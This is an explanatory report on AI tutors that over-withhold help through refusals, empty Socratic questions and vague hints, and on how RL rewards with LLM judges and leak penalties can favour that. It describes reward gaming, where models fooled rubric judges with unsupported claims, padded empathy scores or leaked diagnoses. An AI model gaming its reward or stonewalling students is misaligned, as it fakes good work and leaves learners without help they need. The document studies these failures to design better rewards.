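# Over-withholding by AI tutors: how rewards for good teaching can favour refusals, endless questions and vague hints

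## What it means for an AI tutor to withhold too much

An AI tutor is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to help students learn rather than simply answer their questions. Developers often instruct these tutors to hold back solutions, because a student who copies a solution may learn little from it. A tutor over-withholds when it gives a stuck student less help than they need to take the next step, although it could say more without doing the step for them. The problem matters most to people who train tutors with a numerical reward, since a reward that punishes giving away answers may still give a decent score to a tutor that gives no help.

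### One mistake and five replies

A student solving 3(x − 2) = 12 writes 3x − 2 = 12 and gets stuck. She should have multiplied both terms in the bracket by 3, which gives 3x − 6 = 12 and then x = 6. If she continues from her own line, she gets x = 14/3, which makes the left side of the original equation 8 instead of 12. So she may well know that something is wrong without knowing what. A tutor could reply in these five ways.

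| Reply | What it adds for this student | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't give answers." | Nothing about the equation | Over-withholding (refusal) |
| "What do you think comes next?" | Nothing; if she knew, she would have written it | Over-withholding (stock question) |
| "Look carefully at your work." | At most, that there is a mistake somewhere | Over-withholding (vague hint) |
| "What does the 3 multiply inside the bracket?" | Where the mistake is and which operation to check | Enough help, and she still does the step |
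| "x = 6." | The solution | Answer leakage |

A tutor that keeps asking questions like the one in the second row is engaged in Socratic stonewalling, which means asking a series of questions that add no information the student can use. The other two forms of over-withholding are refusals and vague hints. The verdicts assume an earnest student, one who has tried, is stuck and wants to understand.

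Neither the stock question nor the targeted question contains the answer, but the targeted one shows her where to look. A question can also give too much help. "What is 18 divided by 3?" leaves her one line of arithmetic, and she could get it right without finding out what she did wrong with the bracket. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, treat a tutor as handing over the solution if it states the solution or makes the remaining work trivial, and this report uses "answer leakage" in the same sense. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, found that tutors trained with a low penalty for poor teaching often stated solutions outright or slipped in fragments such as "2+3=?". Questions can therefore give anything from no help to a full solution, so the number of questions a tutor asks is a poor measure of how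 much help a student got.

The scoring scale in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) reflects this by giving its top mark to a short question that withholds the answer and targets the student's specific error or current sub-step. Habitual questioning isn't harmful in itself, either. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes a test of a Socratic tutor that stepped in after each error and guided the student back to the correct response. Students learned more on the skills they practised and reported less frustration, even though they spent nearly twice as long practising.

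Whether a reply withholds too much also depends on the student. "Look carefully at your work" might be enough for a student who understands brackets and made a slip. VanLehn (2007) recounts a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton, who watched young children learn to assemble a puzzle. The children gained most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the child to move forward. Over-withholding means giving less than that, and how much a student needs can change within a conversation. Suppose the student answers the targeted question with "the x". Asking it again would give her no new information, so the tutor ought to say more, perhaps by pointing to the −2.

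Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, saw something similar in the logs of a chemistry tutor. After a scripted question had failed, students recovered in 28.1% of cases when the tutor repeated it and in 39.8% when it addressed their error. These are correlations from real sessions in which the tutor's moves were not randomly assigned.

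Researchers have not settled on a name for over-withholding. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, calls it over-blocking and measures how often his system's own checks revise or block a reply to a scripted student who is honestly stuck. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, report an over-refusal rate, which is the share of dialogues in which the tutor is excessively defensive. Ahtisham and colleagues describe students caught in concept-elicitation loops, where the tutor keeps asking for the relevant concept and the student never reaches the calculation. These terms only partly overlap. For example, the question "What do you think comes next?" could pass all of Pisan's checks and so not count as over-blocking, and a judge looking for defensiveness might or might not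 object to it. A low score on one of these measures therefore doesn't rule out other forms of over-withholding.

### The assistance dilemma

The difficulty is older than language models. In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven named the question of when instruction should give students help and when it should hold help back the "assistance dilemma". LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes the trade-off. With less help, students have to generate and construct knowledge for themselves, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. With more help, they receive information they would not have found alone, but they may engage less and fail to form lasting memories. The student with the bracket could make the same mistake on 4(x − 3) = 20 tomorrow whether she copies down x = 6 or stares at "I can't give answers" for ten minutes. According to LearnLab, the best level of help depends on the goal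 of the lesson and on what the student already knows in relation to that goal.

By default, language models lean towards giving help rather than withholding it. Macina and colleagues attribute this to training text in which answers tend to follow questions, and to later training that rewards a model for being helpful in its very next reply, which puts questions that help only several turns later at a disadvantage. Developers who want a tutor therefore have to prompt the model or train it further to withhold more, and either method can make it withhold too much.

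### How reinforcement learning trains a tutor

In reinforcement learning, a model produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe in full how this works for tutoring. They trained their tutor from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 10,000 maths problems, each with a single numerical answer.

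For each problem, a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plays the student. It is another small open model, and it stays fixed while the tutor changes. Each conversation opens at random with either the student's attempt, which may be right or wrong, or the tutor asking for one. The two then talk until the tutor ends the conversation or they reach 16 turns.

Scoring happens only at the end and covers the whole dialogue. The student model attempts the problem several times with the conversation in its context, and its share of correct answers forms one part of the reward. A third language model, the LLM judge, reads the dialogue under two sets of instructions, one about answer leakage and one about helpfulness, and gives two verdicts under each. If any of the four verdicts is a rejection, the tutor loses a fixed amount, called the leak penalty.

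Other designs keep the same loop and change the scoring. In *PEARL* (2026), the judge scores the whole dialogue on several teaching criteria, including leakage control, Socratic guidance and adaptive teaching, and a dialogue it considers incomplete cannot earn a positive reward. This kind of pass-or-fail condition, called a gate, could deny a positive reward to a tutor that withholds help until the turns run out, provided the judge recognises the dialogue as incomplete.

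The algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes in the model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares dialogues about the same problem with one another. They run eight dialogues per problem. In standard GRPO each dialogue gets an advantage, its reward measured against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

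Training raises the probability of the tutor's words in dialogues with a positive advantage and lowers it in dialogues with a negative one. The student's words don't count in the update.

Because each dialogue's reward is compared with the group mean, a useless dialogue can score above average when most of the others are worse. In an invented example, a group contains eight dialogues about 3(x − 2) = 12. In five of them the tutor leaks the answer and, after the penalty, gets −0.5. In two it asks only stock questions, the student fails, the judge finds no fault, and the reward is 0. In one it asks about the bracket, the student works out the answer, and the reward is 0.9. The group mean is −0.2. The good dialogue is 1.1 above the mean, but the two stock-question dialogues are also 0.2 above it, so the update makes stock questions more likely too. If four of the eight dialogues had been good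 and only two had leaked the answer, the mean would be 0.325 and the stock-question dialogues would fall below it. If all eight had used only stock questions and scored 0, every advantage would be zero and the tutor would learn nothing from the group.

The example depends on the judge finding no fault with a string of stock questions. The helpfulness instructions might prevent that, since Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a tutor should offer constructive support suited to the context. But the violations they name under helpfulness are giving full answers and dominating the conversation, and in both the tutor does too much.

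Credit assignment is another weakness, because all the tutor's turns in a dialogue share a single advantage. If a tutor asks three empty questions and then the useful one about the bracket, training reinforces all four equally.

### Reward gaming

Reward gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means that a model earns a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a clear case in which an LLM judge scored answers to science questions against a rubric, a written list of criteria. One model increasingly earned high scores by claiming to meet the criteria without supplying the content. Late in training, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.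 The score of a second model, prepared differently before reinforcement learning, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. How easily the same kind of judge is fooled can therefore depend on what the model was already inclined to write.

The closest thing to stonewalling in conversational training comes from medicine. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a model to conduct consultations, warns that an agent could learn to accumulate reward by asking repetitive but technically safe questions. Early in training, its developers instead saw, on a minor scale, a model raise its empathy score by repeating empathetic statements that carried little information.

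*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports a tutor gaming its reward in the opposite direction from withholding. When the reward emphasised whether a group of medical students eventually reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too early. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor could become too agreeable and soften its corrections of dangerous inferences. These cases show that tutors do game rewards, but they don't directly support the idea that tutors do so by withholding. They suggest that a designer should ask how a tutor could easily earn a particular reward without teaching well.

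### Three claims that need different evidence

People easily move from the claim that a reward would score stonewalling well to the claim that a trained tutor stonewalls, and then to the claim that the reward caused this. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

A designer can test the claim about scoring without training anything, by writing a dialogue in which the tutor asks the bracket student "What do you think comes next?" eight times and running it through the student model and the judge. A high reward would reveal a weakness in the scoring. The tutor might still not learn to exploit that weakness in training, because it would have to produce such dialogues and they would have to score higher than the others in their group.

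Reading what a tutor writes to stuck students can show whether it stonewalls, but not why, because a prompt can produce the same behaviour as a training reward. Ahtisham and colleagues took 150 moments at which real chemistry students had got stuck and replayed them under three sets of instructions. A baseline tutor gave the answer directly in 50.7% of its responses, while a tutor instructed not to give direct answers asked a follow-up question every time. Some of those questions may have been good, so the tutor was not necessarily stonewalling, but changing the prompt was enough to make it always ask one. People also build such tutors deliberately. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, made a question-only tutor to compare with one that gives more help when the learner stalls.

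Testing the causal claim calls for an experiment that trains the same starting model under two rewards differing in only one respect, then compares how the resulting tutors treat students who are stuck. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on leakage, where the tutor gives away the solution. Macina and colleagues removed the gates from their reward, one of which rules out giving the solution. The resulting tutor gave it in 61% of dialogues, more often than the tutor trained with the gates.

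The nearest equivalent for over-withholding is the work of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, who trained the same model under a range of penalties. As the penalty rose, leakage tended to fall, and so did the solve-rate gain, which is how much more often the student solves the problem after the dialogue than before it. Stonewalling would produce that drop, but so would simply ending the leaks, because a simulated student that has just read "x = 6" will usually answer 6. Distinguishing these explanations requires reading the dialogues in which the student stayed stuck and checking whether the tutor could have given more useful help.

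The same caution applies to their remark about LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model. It leaked in only 0.9% of dialogues and raised the simulated student's solve rate by only 4.3 percentage points, and they suggest that it "might overpenalize leaking". They may be right, but they were studying another company's finished model, and a small gain with one simulated student cannot show what reward the model was trained with.

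## Deciding how much help a student should get

Anyone who says a tutor gives too little help needs some idea of the right amount. The research supports a policy of adjusting help as the student works. The student tries first, then the tutor gives a little help and adds more each time that help fails. The evidence for this policy covers the harm of both handing over answers and leaving students stuck.

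### The case for withholding

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for holding back answers. It reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 maths students at a high school in Turkey. The journal PNAS published the final version in 2025.

The students attended four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without AI. Every exam problem tested the same concept as one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in what they could use during practice. The first group had only a textbook and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 with a short instruction to tutor the student. The third had the textbook, notes and GPT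 Tutor, the same chat window with a much longer prompt designed to protect learning. The scores below come from Bastani and colleagues' earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Group | Practice score (0 to 1) | Exam score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.137 higher (48%) | 0.054 lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.361 higher (127%) | 0.004 lower (no detectable difference) |

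Students with GPT Base did better while they had it and worse once they lost it. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a crutch, and its mistakes offer some support for this. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Many students had probably just copied the answers, since studying the faulty solutions might well have led them to repeat the errors in the exam.

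GPT Tutor largely removed the harm but didn't produce a benefit. Given the standard error on its exam result, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% below the control group to 7% above it. Its users still believed they had done better in the exam, which is a reason not to use students' own sense of progress as the target.

### What GPT Tutor had to work with

GPT Tutor did much more than ask questions, so this trial doesn't show that tutors should only ask questions. Bastani and colleagues print its prompt for the problem of finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Teachers prepared the correct four-step solution in the prompt, along with likely mistakes and how to respond to them. If a student gave the slope as 2, for example, the tutor had to warn her that the equation wasn't in gradient-intercept form.

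The general instructions also allowed a lot of help. The tutor had to ask for the student's work first, then point out any mistake and explain why it was wrong. Its hint could include the next step. It had to start with as little information as possible and could add more if the student still struggled, but it could never give the full solution.

GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base in both the information it had and what it could reveal, and the trial's results do not show the effect of either difference alone. Having the right solution probably explains at least some of GPT Tutor's lead in practice scores, given how often GPT Base was wrong. No group had a tutor that only asked questions. The trial supports withholding complete solutions from students during practice, but not withholding hints, corrections or next steps.

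Unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without off-the-shelf AI. All the students then took tests without AI. In the March version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes report that students with AI access scored 0.25 standard deviations higher and kept the advantage a week later. The researchers attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

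That may explain why the two experiments disagree. The essay writers could hand over some of the writing and still learn the topic, whereas the maths students handed over the skill the exam tested. If so, a tutor should be most careful about helping with the step the student is there to learn. If a student is practising brackets, telling her that 12 + 6 is 18 does little harm.

### The case for telling

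A question can help a student only if she knows the answer or can work it out. If nobody has shown her that 3(x − 2) means 3x − 6, the tutor may ask about the bracket many times and get nowhere. A worked example, a problem with each step of its solution written out, can supply what she is missing. But according to the research summarised in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), students learn from full solutions only if they explain the reason for each step to themselves. A tutor that shows a solution should therefore ask the student to do something with it afterwards.

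Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested worked solutions with 274 participants across four areas of maths. Participants who received solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for a control group with no help. Solutions written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference from ChatGPT's was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that people can learn from worked solutions, but not whether they would have learned more from hints.

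Leaving a student without an explanation also has risks. Education researchers use the term "wheel-spinning" for students who practise a skill at length and still fail to master it. In the chemistry logs that Ahtisham and colleagues analysed, students became less likely to give a fully correct answer the longer they stayed stuck in a conversation. After the first stuck turn, the next answer was fully correct 39.7% of the time. The rate fell to 26.2% after a third stuck turn in a row and was 18.8% from the sixth onwards. Among students who had asked for help, it fell from 47.0% to 12.5%.

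Some of that decline must arise because students with the deepest difficulties stay stuck longest. But the link between the type of reply and recovery also changed. With each further stuck turn, the odds ratio linking a follow-up question to recovery fell by 17%, while the one for addressing the student's error rose by 14%. Recovery was somewhat less likely after a partial answer, perhaps because the tutor gave partial answers to the students in most trouble, or because those answers didn't address the actual mistake.

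Older tutoring software often ended its sequence of hints with a "bottom-out" hint that states the answer. This ensures that the student can continue, but it also gives her a reason to click past the earlier hints. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* describes how students overuse answers if getting help takes too little effort, and give up on correcting the mistake if it takes too much. A tutor can require a moderate amount of effort by asking for a new attempt before each further hint.

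### Struggle followed by instruction

In productive failure, a teaching design associated with the learning scientist Manu Kapur, students struggle with a problem before they receive instruction on it. Ahtisham and colleagues, summarising Kapur's work, write that this can deepen conceptual understanding but that the benefit depends on how teachers support the struggle. This suggests that productive failure does not justify simply leaving students stuck.

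Instruction after the failed attempt is part of the design. A student who has tried 3(x − 2) = 12 and got an answer that doesn't fit has a reason to pay attention when someone explains the bracket. A tutor that asks eight questions and then runs out of turns never gives her that explanation. Research on human tutors suggests a similar order. Ahtisham and colleagues cite 2003 work by VanLehn and others, which found that tutors' explanations were most effective when they came after a student's impasse rather than before it. That is a reason to delay an explanation until the student has tried, but not to omit it.

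### Two experiments with Socratic tutors

Asher, Cao and Carvalho tested a tutor that asks first and tells later in *Turning Errors into Successes*. They recruited 400 adults in the United States who had failed a screening question on setting up equations, and gave each of them three practice problems about fences. In one, a rectangular yard uses 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate in one side, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of feedback:

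- the correct equation alone
- the correct equation with a generic explanation
- the same explanation plus an account, written by a language model, of the participant's own error
- a chat with a Socratic tutor

The Socratic tutor had the correct equation and a prepared explanation. For its first six replies, it asked guiding questions without giving the answer. If the participant still hadn't produced a correct equation after that, the tutor stated it and explained why it was right.

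One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out a whole side of the yard to make room for the gate. The tutor first asked for the perimeter of the yard without a gate, then how the gate would change the total. When the participant repeated the mistake, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just a 10-foot section. That question directly addressed the misunderstanding, and the participant then wrote the correct equation.

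Participants reached a correct equation through the chat after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. Everyone then took a test that included three harder versions of the practice problems. The Socratic group averaged 54% on these, compared with 48% for the generic explanation and 42% for the personalised one. The Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups combined, with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers found no difference on two questions that went beyond the practised skills.

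The Socratic sessions also lasted 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the others, so extra practice may account for some of the gain. The experiment cannot show that endless questioning works, because every Socratic participant had a tutor that would eventually give an explanation. It also cannot show how much that explanation contributed, since no group had the same tutor without it.

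*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing endless questioning. The study involved 66 graduate students over three 75-minute programming sessions in a mobile robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. One group's tutor kept replying with open-ended, reflective questions. The other group's tutor made students improve a poorly written request before it would respond. Students took a test before and after each session.

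In the first session, the Socratic group did worse on the programming tasks. Learning gains did not differ detectably between the two groups in either of the first two sessions. In the third, the Socratic group's test scores improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than the other group's, but the Socratic group had started that session 0.52 lower, so it finished only about 0.20 ahead. Unusually low scores tend to be followed by more typical ones, which could explain part of the improvement. Neither tutor simply answered whatever students asked, so the experiment doesn't compare asking students questions with giving them answers.

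Fifty-two students later used an unrestricted chatbot for a course project. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mainly sent requests aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. A questioning tutor might therefore improve how students use AI once the restrictions are gone. But graduate students in robotics usually have plenty of relevant knowledge that questions can draw out, so the result may not carry over to a beginner who doesn't know how brackets work.

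### Choosing the next reply

In 1999, Wood and Wood gave the basic rule for adjusting help, which they called "contingent tutoring". The tutor gives more specific help after the student fails and less specific help after the student succeeds. Combining this rule with the evidence on telling gives designers a procedure to aim for.

1. Ask for an attempt. One line of working is enough. If the student cannot start, ask something smaller, as GPT Tutor did when it asked what students knew about the slopes of parallel lines. Insisting on a full attempt from someone who cannot begin is itself over-withholding.
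2. Work out what went wrong. The tutor should have a correct solution and, where possible, a list of common mistakes. It may also need to ask how the student got her answer, because 3x − 2 could be a slip or a misunderstanding.
3. Start with the least help that addresses the mistake. A beginner may need to start higher than a student who usually gets these problems right, and Pisan's eight-rung ladder for programming students allows for this.
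4. Give more specific help after each failed attempt. "I don't know" should count as a failed attempt if the student has been trying. Rewording the previous question does not count as more help.
5. When the ladder is exhausted, tell the student the step and explain it.
6. Set a new problem of the same kind, and start with little help again.

Ending with a new problem matters because a student can copy a step without understanding it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a UK classroom trial, AI-supported help showed an advantage only when students faced a new challenge. A new problem also gives the student less reason to type "I don't know" until the tutor gives the answer, because she will soon have to do the same thing herself.

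The tutor should normally start this procedure after an error instead of waiting for a request, since students may not ask for help. In a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, students did not engage with it in most sessions where they made errors.

None of these studies tested how many failures a tutor should allow at each level. Moving up a level after every failure is a reasonable starting point, given how quickly the chemistry students' chances of recovery fell. A tutor that did this would usually explain the step sooner than the one in *Turning Errors into Successes* did, so a designer should compare it with slower versions on the students who will use it.

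Leaving the counting to the language model is also risky. The chemistry tutor's developers had instructed it to give "increasingly specific, targeted hints" after wrong or incomplete answers. Yet when a scripted question failed, it mainly responded with another scripted question in 299 cases and with an attempt to address the error in only 88. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, ordinary code checked each equation, counted the tutor's replies and switched the tutor's instructions after the sixth. An external counter like this can make sure the tutor eventually tells the student the answer.

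### AutoTutor's four moves

AutoTutor, a conversational tutoring system that predates large language models, used a fixed order of moves: pump, hint, prompt and assertion. A pump asks the student to say more, a hint points her towards the missing idea, a prompt asks her to fill in a specific missing piece, and an assertion states the idea outright. According to Pisan, AutoTutor produced large learning gains.

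Applied to the student who turned 3(x − 2) = 12 into 3x − 2 = 12, the moves might look like this.

| Move | What the tutor could write | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | "How did you get from the first line to the second?" | Explain her working, then find and correct the mistake |
| Hint | "What does the 3 multiply inside the bracket?" | Notice that it also multiplies the −2 |
| Prompt | "3 times x is 3x. What is 3 times −2?" | Do the multiplication, correct her line and solve it |
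| Assertion | "The 3 multiplies both terms, so the left side is 3x − 6." | Solve 3x − 6 = 12 |

The pump contains no new information, but she can answer it, unlike "What do you think comes next?" If she replies, "I multiplied the x by 3," the tutor has a good idea of what she misunderstood. Asking her to explain again would be stonewalling, so the tutor moves to the hint. If she answers the hint with "the x", it has failed, and the tutor moves to the prompt.

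If she now says −6, the tutor should stop adding help and ask her to correct her line. If she says −5, or says −6 but cannot see where it belongs, the tutor should tell her that the line is 3x − 6 = 12 and explain that 3(x − 2) means three lots of x − 2, so the 2 is subtracted three times. She can then add 6 to both sides to get 3x = 18, and divide by 3 to get x = 6. Telling her this on the first turn would have taken away the step she was there to practise, but after three failed attempts it gives her a way to continue. A judge therefore needs to see the earlier turns to decide whether the tutor gave away too much.

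If she cannot solve 3x − 6 = 12 either, she has a second difficulty, and the tutor can use the same moves for that step before giving a full worked solution. When she finishes, the tutor sets 4(x − 3) = 20. If she has understood the bracket, she will write 4x − 12 = 20 and get x = 8. If she writes 4x − 3 = 20 and gets 5.75, she probably still has the original misunderstanding. The tutor could then show her a worked example and ask her to explain why the number outside the bracket multiplies both terms.

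## Setting the penalty for giving away the answer

A tutor that gives more help after each failed attempt will sometimes tell a student a step, and a judge may mistake this for giving away the answer. If the penalty is large enough, these mistakes can mean the tutor earns more reward by giving no help at all. The reward used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues is useful to examine because they published the formula, the judge's instructions and the results for several penalty sizes.

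### The formula

Each dialogue earns

reward = solve rate + (accepted − 1) × λ

The solve rate is the fraction of eight attempts that the simulated student gets right after the dialogue. "Accepted" is 1 if all four of the judge's verdicts are approvals and 0 otherwise. λ is the leak penalty. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the student gets six of the eight attempts right. The tutor earns 0.75 if the judge accepts the dialogue and 0 if it doesn't.

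Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version, in which any rejection sets the whole reward to −λ. The rejected dialogue above would then earn −0.75, the same as a rejected dialogue after which the student got nothing right.

Apart from the judge's verdicts, only the solve rate rewards the tutor for helping. A tutor that contributes nothing still gets some of this reward, since the student model can solve about 25% of these problems alone. Rewarding the improvement over the student's unaided solve rate would make no difference in the standard version, because GRPO compares dialogues about the same problem and the same amount would be subtracted from each dialogue's reward.

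The tutor can also earn a bonus of 0.1 by ending the conversation before the turn limit. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues added the bonus to discourage needlessly long dialogues, and they instruct the tutor not to stop too early. But the tutor gets the bonus whether or not the student has understood anything, so it can also earn it by refusing to help and ending the conversation quickly.

### What the judge rejects

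Under the leakage instructions, the judge decides whether the tutor guided the student properly or revealed too much too early. The unacceptable behaviours are giving the full answer at the start, revealing all the key steps in one message without involving the student, and walking through the entire solution without engaging her.

The helpfulness instructions are mostly about style. The student should do most of the talking, and the judge must reject a dialogue if the tutor talks much more than the student, if its messages are too long, if it mixes languages, if the conversation sounds unnatural, or if a message is empty or cut off.

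Neither set of instructions lists giving too little help as a reason for rejection, but a strict judge could still reject some cases of it. Under the leakage instructions, a tutor should give hints and feedback as well as ask questions, and should give more detail when the student doesn't understand. Under the helpfulness instructions, a judge might consider eight identical questions unnatural. A tutor that reworded its unhelpful questions each time would probably be less likely to be rejected.

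The examples may also lead the judge to favour questions. In the printed example of good guidance in the leakage instructions, a student asks how to integrate x·e^(2x). The tutor asks three questions, and the student answers the first two correctly. In the helpfulness example, the tutor asks which part of a fractions problem is confusing, then whether the student remembers how to reduce fractions. Neither example shows a student who fails to answer and needs to be told more.

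Suppose the student who wrote 3x − 2 = 12 has made three failed attempts, and the tutor tells her that the 3 multiplies both terms, so the left side is 3x − 6. The judge could accept this as a clarification or reject it because the tutor solved a key step. Rejecting it would be a false leak flag, which means wrongly deciding that a legitimate hint gave away the answer. False leak flags are probably most common with explicit hints like this one, which very stuck students need.

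Real leaks can also be hard to spot. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one dialogue as an example of good guidance. It is about someone who pressed the square-root key instead of the squaring key and got 9. The tutor states that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and then asks for the answer. The student replies "81". The tutor gave away an answer, and that answer was wrong, because the original number was 81 and its square is 6,561.

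### When withholding earns more

An invented example shows how judge errors and λ interact. After talking to a helpful tutor, the student solves the problem 60% of the time, but the judge wrongly rejects 30% of the dialogues. After talking to a withholding tutor, the student solves it 25% of the time, and the judge rejects 2% of the dialogues. Their average rewards are:

- helpful tutor: 0.60 − 0.30λ
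- withholding tutor: 0.25 − 0.02λ

The two tutors' average rewards are equal when 0.28λ = 0.35, which gives λ = 1.25. With any larger penalty, the withholding tutor earns more. For example, at λ = 1.5 it averages 0.22, while the helpful tutor averages 0.15. In general, the break-even penalty is the difference in solve rates divided by the difference in rejection rates.

In the hard version, the two tutors' average rewards are equal at a lower λ because a rejected dialogue also loses its solve rate. If solving and rejection are independent, the helpful tutor's average reward is 0.70 × 0.60 − 0.30λ, or 0.42 − 0.30λ. The withholding tutor's is 0.98 × 0.25 − 0.02λ, or 0.245 − 0.02λ, which is higher once λ exceeds 0.625.

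Solving and rejection may well be correlated, since a more explicit hint is more likely both to lead the student to the answer and to be wrongly flagged as a leak. In the extreme case, the student solves the problem after every rejected dialogue with the helpful tutor. The hard version then discards half of that tutor's successes, and the break-even penalty falls to about 0.2. The standard version still counts the solve rate after a rejection, so its break-even penalty stays at 1.25.

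A penalty can also be too small. Consider a third tutor, which leaks the answer. The student then solves the problem 95% of the time, and the judge rejects 90% of the dialogues. In the standard version, leaking earns more than helping until λ reaches 0.58, so the designer has to choose a penalty between 0.58 and 1.25. The next table shows how this range changes with the judge's errors if the rest of the example stays the same.

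| Helpful dialogues the judge wrongly rejects | Leaking beats helping below λ = | Withholding beats helping above λ = | Withholding beats helping above λ = (hard version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 4.38 | 3.69 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

In the last row, no penalty works in the standard version, because any λ high enough to deter leaking also makes withholding more rewarding than helping. In the hard version, the helpful tutor beats the leaking one even at λ = 0, because most leaking dialogues get no credit for their solve rate. A designer who uses the hard version can therefore keep λ small.

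The bonus for ending early also affects the break-even point. If the withholding tutor always received the extra 0.1 and the helpful tutor never did, the standard break-even would fall from 1.25 to 0.89.

### The cost of requiring four approvals

A judge that wrongly rejects 30% of good dialogues may sound unusually bad, but requiring unanimous approval can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose each verdict wrongly rejects a good dialogue 8.5% of the time, whether through a false leak flag or an unfair complaint about style. If the four verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one is a rejection is

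1 − (1 − 0.085)⁴ = 1 − 0.915⁴ ≈ 0.30

In practice, verdicts are correlated. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe using several judges as a way to avoid overfitting to one judge model, but all four of their training verdicts came from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which will probably misjudge a hint again if it has misjudged it once.

The break-even penalty depends on how often the four verdicts agree, even when the error rate per verdict stays the same. If all four always agreed, the judge would wrongly reject only 8.5% of good dialogues, and the break-even penalty would be about 5.4. If the two verdicts under each set of instructions always agreed but the two pairs were independent, the judge would wrongly reject about 16%, and the break-even penalty would be about 2.5.

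Research on other judging tasks suggests that repeated verdicts add much less information than their number implies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as n correlated ones:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

He tested nine models from seven families and found an average error correlation of 0.39, so together they are about as informative as two independent votes. Judges from the same family tend to make even more similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of models to check labels for online shopping, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. At 0.53, four verdicts are about as informative as 1.5 independent ones.

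Giving judges different prompts may not do much to reduce the errors they share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that on their main set of comparisons, judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors than judges with different styles. But every judge in that study had to choose the better of two responses. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' two sets of instructions cover different faults, so judges following them may share fewer errors.

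When the judge's errors are correlated, it makes fewer false rejections overall, but they are more predictable. If it rejects the hint "the 3 multiplies both terms" almost every time, training will teach the tutor to avoid that kind of hint. Scattered errors would spread the lost reward across many kinds of help.

A designer could require two rejections before applying the penalty. With four independent verdicts and an 8.5% error rate, this would cut wrongful rejections from 30% to about 4%. It would also miss more leaks. If each verdict catches a real leak 70% of the time, requiring two rejections lowers the share of leaks caught from 99% to 92%. Both differences are smaller when the verdicts are correlated. To test a real judge, teachers could label a sample of tutoring dialogues and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set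 in this way to estimate both accuracy and shared errors.

### Results at different penalties

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their tutors on 500 problems held out from training. Gemma3-27B, a model from another family, judged whether the tutor leaked the solution in each dialogue. The teaching score comes from Ped-RM, a separate model that was trained to rate tutors' replies and was not used in the reward.

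| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (percentage points) | Dialogues with leakage | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before tutor training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
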